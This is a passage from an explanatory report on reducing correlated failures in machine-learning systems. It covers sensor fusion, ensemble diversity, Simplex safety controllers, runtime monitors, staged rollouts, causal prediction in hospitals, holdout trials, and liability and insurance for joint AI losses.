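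Regulators therefore cover joint failure only partly. They cover it best in finance, where a public body has data on many firms and is responsible for the whole system. Even there, a stress test covers only the shocks its designers choose. In driving and medicine, regulators can act forcefully against a faulty product, but neither US recall law nor the FDA's change plans require competing manufacturers to test their models on the same cases. Two pedestrian detectors could each satisfy every applicable rule while missing the same people at night, and the regulator would have no measure of how often they fail together.

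## Methods for reducing shared failure and breaking feedback loops

Without rules requiring manufacturers to test their models on the same cases, developers, operators and hospitals have to reduce joint failures themselves. They can make models err on different cases, rely less on any one model, or limit how many devices can fail at once. They can also keep a model's influence out of the data used to judge it, and agree in advance on who pays for a joint loss. Every method leaves some shared causes of failure in place, and several slightly worsen ordinary performance.

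### Different sensors

Adding a LiDAR to a camera removes darkness as a shared cause of failure, but others remain. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often the two sensors still fail together. They ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the same scenes from a public driving dataset and recorded which detectors, if any, found each of 187,544 objects.

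The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the LiDAR detector missed 39.8%. If their errors were independent, 21% of the objects would have been missed by both detectors, but the actual figure was 31.2%. Adding the camera therefore removed about a fifth of the LiDAR's misses, when it would have removed nearly half if the errors were independent.

| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
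|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

The excess appears in every row, so distance can't fully explain it. The type of object also matters, since both detectors missed 46% of bicycles but only 23% of cars. A car would miss something in its path much less often than this, because many of the objects were far away and a moving car has many chances to detect each one.

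Some causes of failure affect both the camera and the LiDAR directly. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a LiDAR at the same time, which led to significantly more safety violations. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds software delays and calibration faults to these causes. If a knock turns a LiDAR by two degrees, an object 50 metres away appears about 1.7 metres to one side, so the combined data is wrong even though each sensor seems to work normally by itself.

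### Training models to differ

Developers can also change what models learn from or what they aim for. For example, the weather models trained to produce a range of outcomes were much less prone to underpredicting record heat. Negative correlation learning goes further and rewards models for differing from each other. It applies to an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs the system combines, here by averaging. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, give its loss for one training example:

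L = (1/M) Σ (fₘ − y)² − λ · (1/M) Σ (fₘ − F)²

M is the number of models, fₘ is the output of model m, F is the average output and y is the right answer. The first term is the models' average squared error. The second term measures how far their outputs spread around F, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that spread counts. Each training step moves every model towards the right answer and, more weakly, away from F.

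The method works because the squared error of the average equals the models' average squared error minus their spread. If the right answer is 10 and two models output 12 and 10, their average squared error is 2, their spread is 1, and the squared error of their average, 11, is 1. Each model trains independently when λ = 0, and only the error of the average counts when λ = 1.

This goal suits a system that averages its models, but not one that uses the second model as a backup. Suppose the true value is 10 and the models output 12 and 8. Their average is correct, so the loss at λ = 1 is zero. But if any error above 1 is dangerous, both models have failed, and switching from one to the other doesn't help.

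Reeve and Brown prove, for a simplified type of network, that the best λ is always below 1 when the data contain noise. In their experiments, the error on new data typically fell at first as λ increased, then rose sharply near 1.

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 ensembles and found that encouraging diversity improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Large networks already predict most inputs correctly and with high confidence, so making their predictions differ mostly worsens correct ones. In a comparison of over 1,000 ensembles, mixing different designs helped slightly, but using more powerful models helped far more, even though their predictions were less diverse. These tests scored the combined prediction, so the more diverse ensembles may still have had lower co-failure rates.

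Training the models together can also produce only apparent diversity. One model could add 5 to every output while another subtracts 5, which increases the spread without changing the average. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) found that this kind of effect made jointly trained ensembles generalise badly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore trains its language models one after another.

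### Several models from one dataset

Cohen and colleagues target the co-failure rate directly. They ask whether a developer with one dataset can train k accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. They study a yes-or-no task in which every case has a fixed right answer.

A shared error can come from the data or from random choices during training, such as the parameters' starting values. Retraining with new random choices will probably help if an unlucky choice caused the error, but it won't help if the data contain nothing about a certain group.

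Their guarantee covers the second cause. It requires a training method whose prediction for any given person depends little on which dataset the developer happened to collect. If the random choices stay the same, two fresh datasets must lead to the same prediction with probability at least 1 − ρ. Let q be the chance that a single trained model gets this person wrong, and assume it is below one half. The developer trains k models on the same data, each with new random choices. With probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of dataset:

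P(all k models are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

For q = 5%, ρ = 1% and three models, the bound is 0.8%. But the guarantee may not hold for up to 10% of datasets, twice the error rate of a single model, so it is of little use here. Lowering ρ to 0.01% cuts the bound to about 0.13% and the share of exceptions to 1%, but the data needed grow roughly with 1/ρ², so this would take thousands of times as much.

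For most purposes, Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing the data among the models instead. Suppose a model trained on all the data is wrong on 4% of people, and each of two models trained on separate halves is wrong on 5%. If everyone is equally hard to classify, the two models both fail on 0.25% of people. If the same 5% are hard for any model, both fail on 5%, which is worse than the 4% from using the full-data model twice. Splitting therefore helps unless the errors fall heavily on the same people.

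The paper contains proofs but no experiments. Its results don't remove weaknesses that models inherit from a shared base model, and neither splitting nor retraining can add a group missing from the data.

### When a weaker model improves a vote

Suppose an engineer adds two weaker detectors to one that answers yes-or-no questions, and takes a majority vote. The vote differs from the first detector's answer only when both of the others disagree with it. Voting is therefore more accurate than using the first detector alone if the added detectors together correct its errors more often than they overrule its right answers.

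| The two added detectors | Errors corrected | Right answers overruled | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, all errors independent | 6.4% | 3.6% | 92.8% |
| 70% accurate, all errors independent | 4.9% | 8.1% | 86.8% |
| 80% accurate, always wrong together | 8% | 18% | 80% |
| 70% accurate, never wrong on the same case as another detector | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The last row is an ideal that real detectors won't reach, but it shows that a weak detector can be valuable if it fails on different inputs from the others. If the errors are independent, the added detectors must be more than 75% accurate to help.

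In a driving-simulator study, Nagao and Machida paired a detector called FCOS, which scored 0.570 alone, with weaker detectors and accepted anything that either detector in a pair found. Adding YOLOv8n, which scored 0.522 alone, raised the score to 0.585. Adding SSD, which scored 0.427 alone, lowered it to 0.551, even though FCOS and SSD were wrong together less often than any of the other 20 pairs tested. The score probably fell because accepting every detection also let in SSD's false ones.

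Buyers also need a way to choose models that differ. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a different vendor is weak evidence of a different model, because vendors train on overlapping public data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates differences from patterns in models' ordinary written answers, without access to their code or training data. Its estimate predicted which models would give the same wrong answers on ten separate groups of tests. By a simpler measure of text difference, models whose texts differed more were slightly more likely to fail together.

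### A simple controller that can overrule the model

A vote among models still depends on learned models, however different they are. The Simplex architecture reduces that dependence by pairing a learned controller with a much simpler one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a safe controller that typically just halts the system or keeps it stable, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor can return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable again, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025).

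The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent harm. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop, plus another 7.5 metres if detection and switching take half a second. If the monitor doesn't begin to respond until an obstacle is 25 metres away, the car cannot stop in time.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. It doesn't also have to drive well, so engineers can keep it simple enough to verify.

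*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to obstacle detection. It builds on an earlier design in which a conventional algorithm, with no learned parameters, looks for obstacles in LiDAR data. For geometric reasons, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned model misses an obstacle that the algorithm finds, the car makes a full stop.

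Full stops are often more cautious than necessary. In the new design, the safety layer first sends the learned planner the limits that its planned action would break, and the planner calculates another action. If the new action passes the check, the car carries it out. Otherwise the safety layer imposes its own safe action.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always satisfies the safety limits if the check never approves an unsafe action, the car starts in a state from which a safe action will always be available, and the safety layer is operating within its stated conditions. A broken LiDAR or an obstacle too low to detect would put the safety layer outside those conditions.

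The guarantee also covers only collisions with obstacles. It would not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses or entering empty closed lanes, because no obstacle was in the way. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that a monitor simpler than the main system can detect only some of that system's errors.

Some monitors also depend on the perception they are meant to protect. The one in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) assumes perfect knowledge of obstacle positions. If a real system took those positions from the car's learned detector, the safety check would also miss any pedestrian the detector missed.

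### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A model can also abstain, or give no answer, when an input looks too different from its training data. Developers choose a measure of unfamiliarity and a threshold, and the system uses its fallback whenever an input's score exceeds the threshold.

The main drawback of runtime monitoring is false alarms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors for a vision system that helps land aircraft. One combination cut the remaining hazard from 0.202 to 0.127 on the study's own scale, but many safety gains came with substantial false alarms.

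A monitor's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones when model errors are rare. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 100,000 inputs. A monitor that flags 95% of the errors and 2% of the correct answers raises 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones. If each alarm stops a car, the monitor may cause more trouble than it prevents.

A milder fallback causes less disruption. The National Academies recommend that a car that cannot reliably identify an object 100 metres ahead slow down and move closer, which may make identification possible. If the object is new and seems able to move, the car should also keep well clear of it.

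Abstention fails when the monitor shares the model's blind spot, as the novelty detector described earlier can. Many monitors read the numbers that the model computes internally from each image. If a person in an unusual costume produces the same numbers as an empty pavement, no monitor that reads only those numbers can tell the two images apart. A monitor that processes the image separately could still share the blind spot if it was trained on the same incomplete data.

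*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) notes that earlier methods for predicting missed objects use only the detector's own signals, and adds information from a separate foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. This can help if the foundation model captures information that the detector doesn't. Developers should still test the two models together on cases the detector gets wrong, because easy cases may account for most of a monitor's average accuracy.

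### Staged rollout and mixed versions

None of these methods rules out a fault shared by every device, so operators also limit how many devices a fault can affect. In a staged rollout, they install an update on a few devices, check the results, and then install it on the rest. This limits the spread of new faults but also delays any repairs the update contains.

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has a known fault that causes one incident every ten days. An update will remove it but has a 10% chance of adding a new fault, which would cause one incident a day across the fleet and take 30 days to trace and reverse. The operator first installs the update on 50 cars and cancels it if any of them has an incident. The table gives the expected number of incidents, ignoring the wait for another update after a cancellation.

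| Length of trial | Known fault, during the wait | New fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 7 days | 0.67 | 2.14 | 2.81 |
| 14 days | 1.33 | 1.54 | 2.87 |
| 28 days | 2.66 | 0.82 | 3.48 |

The best trial lasts eight or nine days. If the known fault caused an incident every day, the operator should update every car at once. If it caused one every 100 days, the best trial would last more than seven weeks.

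The trial cars should drive in varied places and conditions so that they encounter as many situations that could trigger faults as possible. For example, testing Waymo's August 2025 release only during school holidays would probably not have revealed the school-bus fault.

An operator can also keep two versions in permanent use. Suppose each version has a 0.1% daily chance of a fault that stops every car running it, and crews can reach 200 cars in time. If 1,000 cars all run one version, an average of 0.8 cars a day are left unattended. With two versions on 500 cars each, and independent faults, the average falls only to 0.6, because each failure stops half as many cars but failures happen twice as often. If crews could reach 500 cars, using two versions would cut the average from 0.5 to almost zero.

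Splitting a fleet between two versions requires more testing and leaves less driving experience with each. Successive releases also share most of their data and code, so their faults may not be independent. And if the older version lacks a needed repair, half the fleet keeps a known fault to protect against an unknown one.

### Operating limits and help for the worst day

Operators can keep self-driving cars away from conditions likely to trigger a shared failure, as Waymo did when it restricted its cars during flood warnings. They can also cap how many cars enter one tunnel or district, which limits the blockage even if the trigger is unknown. Both measures reduce service without correcting the model.

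Fallback capacity has to match the number of devices that could need help at once. In the earlier example, 15 remote agents were enough for a city on a normal day, but it needed 60 to keep the longest wait to ten minutes after a power cut. Five cities preparing separately would need 300 agents. If they shared staff, 120 would be enough, with 60 for the affected city and 15 for each of the others.

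That saving depends on only one city needing extra help at a time, which is usually true of local power cuts but not of a faulty update sent to all five cities. Cars that can leave the traffic lane without help are useful in both cases, because a parked car can wait much longer than one blocking a junction.

### Recording treatment and predicting the outcome without it

More models or staff won't help a hospital whose records mix a patient's risk with the effect of treatment. The hospital should store each prediction, whether a doctor saw it, what treatment followed and when. Developers can then aim the model at a causal target, such as the risk of death if the patient were not treated:

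P(death without treatment | patient's characteristics)

Leaving treated patients out of the data isn't enough, because doctors tend to treat the sickest. Suppose half of all patients have a severe illness that kills 60% of those left untreated and 30% of those treated. The rest have a mild illness that kills 20% if untreated and 10% if treated. Doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones.

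The records then show deaths among 28% of untreated patients and 26% of treated ones. Treatment appears almost useless, although it halves the death rate among both severe and mild patients. If the records include severity, developers can correct this by weighting. Each untreated severe patient counts five times, because only one in five severe patients went untreated, and each untreated mild patient counts 1.25 times. The weighted death rate is 40%, which is what the rate would be if no one were treated.

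This method works only if the records include everything that affected both treatment and survival. If doctors judged severity from how a patient looked and did not record that judgment, the bias remains. The method also requires that some similar patients went untreated, which never happens if an alert always leads to treatment.

Predicting how much a patient would benefit from treatment can be more useful than predicting their risk. A patient with a 90% risk that treatment can't change gains nothing from an alert, while one whose risk would fall from 40% to 20% gains a lot. The hypothetical cancer centre described earlier went wrong by choosing patients for radiotherapy by prognosis instead of benefit.

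The same approach can help outside medicine. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe how a bank's prediction of default can lead to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank could instead predict the chance of default at each possible rate, but that would not stop customers from gaming the score.

### Trials and holdout groups

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps is to test it in a randomised trial, as one would test a treatment. A hospital uses the model for randomly chosen patients and compares how many die or recover with and without it. The comparison remains valid when doctors act on the predictions, because their response is part of what the trial measures.

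Researchers often randomise whole wards, since doctors who learn from one patient's alert may treat the next patient differently. But patients on the same ward have correlated outcomes, so the first section's formula for the effective number of independent units applies. With 20 wards of 200 patients and a correlation of 0.01 within each ward, 4,000 patients provide only as much information as about 1,340 independent ones.

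Trials also need many patients to detect a small benefit. A trial needs about 13,500 independent patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 9%. The vendor may have released a new version of the model by the time the trial ends.

A holdout group continues the comparison after launch. The hospital withholds the model's output for a small random group, and their outcomes show what happens without it. To estimate a rate p to within ±w with 95% confidence, the group needs about this many patients:

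n = 1.96² × p(1−p)/w²

In the earlier example, where alerts led to treatment that cut the death rate from 40% to 20%, estimating the 40% rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 patients. If the hospital only needs to know that the rate is above the 30% alert threshold, a margin of 10 points is enough, which takes 92 patients. These numbers barely depend on hospital size, so hospitals with similar patients can share a holdout group and each withhold fewer alerts.

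The ethical objection to a holdout is that patients may die because the hospital hid a useful warning. In this example, withholding alerts from 370 patients would cause about 74 extra deaths, and withholding them from 92 would cause about 18. The usual reply is that hospitals without a holdout can do harm without knowing it. If the retraining cycle described earlier keeps switching the alerts on and off, it causes 100 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. After about 185 patients, it would have caused more deaths than the smaller holdout.

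That reply is weak when the hospital has safer ways to learn the same thing. It could use records from before the launch, or keep the first model instead of retraining it. In this example the benefit of treatment is already clear, so withholding the alerts would be hard to justify.

A holdout is much easier to justify when nobody knows whether an alert helps, since false alarms and unnecessary treatment also harm patients. The hospital can reduce the risk further by withholding only alerts close to the threshold, introducing the model ward by ward in random order, and stopping early if one group does clearly better. An ethics committee should approve the plan before the hospital withholds any alerts.

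Even a good trial or holdout doesn't make errors less correlated. It may show that a model saves lives on average even if the model and the doctors still miss the same patients.

### Capital, liability and insurance

Companies could hold capital buffers, as banks do, to cover some of the remaining losses. However, setting aside capital for rare events is expensive, and it doesn't prevent the failure.

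Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but only up to what they can pay. Suppose a vendor with $200 million in assets has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm in a joint failure. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the vendor can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $200,000 a year. It would reject a safety measure that removed the risk for $500,000 a year, even though the measure would benefit society overall. Courts may also struggle to decide who is responsible when two vendors' models fail because they learned from similar data.

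Insurance works best when claims are independent. If an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, a reserve of about $20 million will nearly always cover independent claims. But if every policy could have a claim at the same time, the insurer needs $1 billion to cover them. If keeping that larger reserve available costs 10% a year, each customer must pay about $100,000 a year on top of the $10,000 for expected claims.

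Some insurers have tried to avoid this risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

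An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not afford 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once from one AI provider's mistake. The executive's concern was correlated losses more than a high average error rate.

The wording of an exclusion determines who loses cover. Verisk's exclusions concern generative AI, so they would probably not affect a hospital's tumour detector, while WR Berkley's proposed wording was broad enough to exclude almost any use of AI. An excluded loss falls on the company that used the model, or on the people harmed if that company can't pay.

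Specialist policies like HSB's may fill part of the gap. An insurer could make them safer to sell by capping its total payout for any one base model and by charging less to customers who can show a low co-failure rate on shared tests. The discount would give customers a reason to choose models that fail differently. But the insurer would need vendors to disclose which base model they use, because if it relies on vendor names alone, it may hold far more of the same risk than it thinks.
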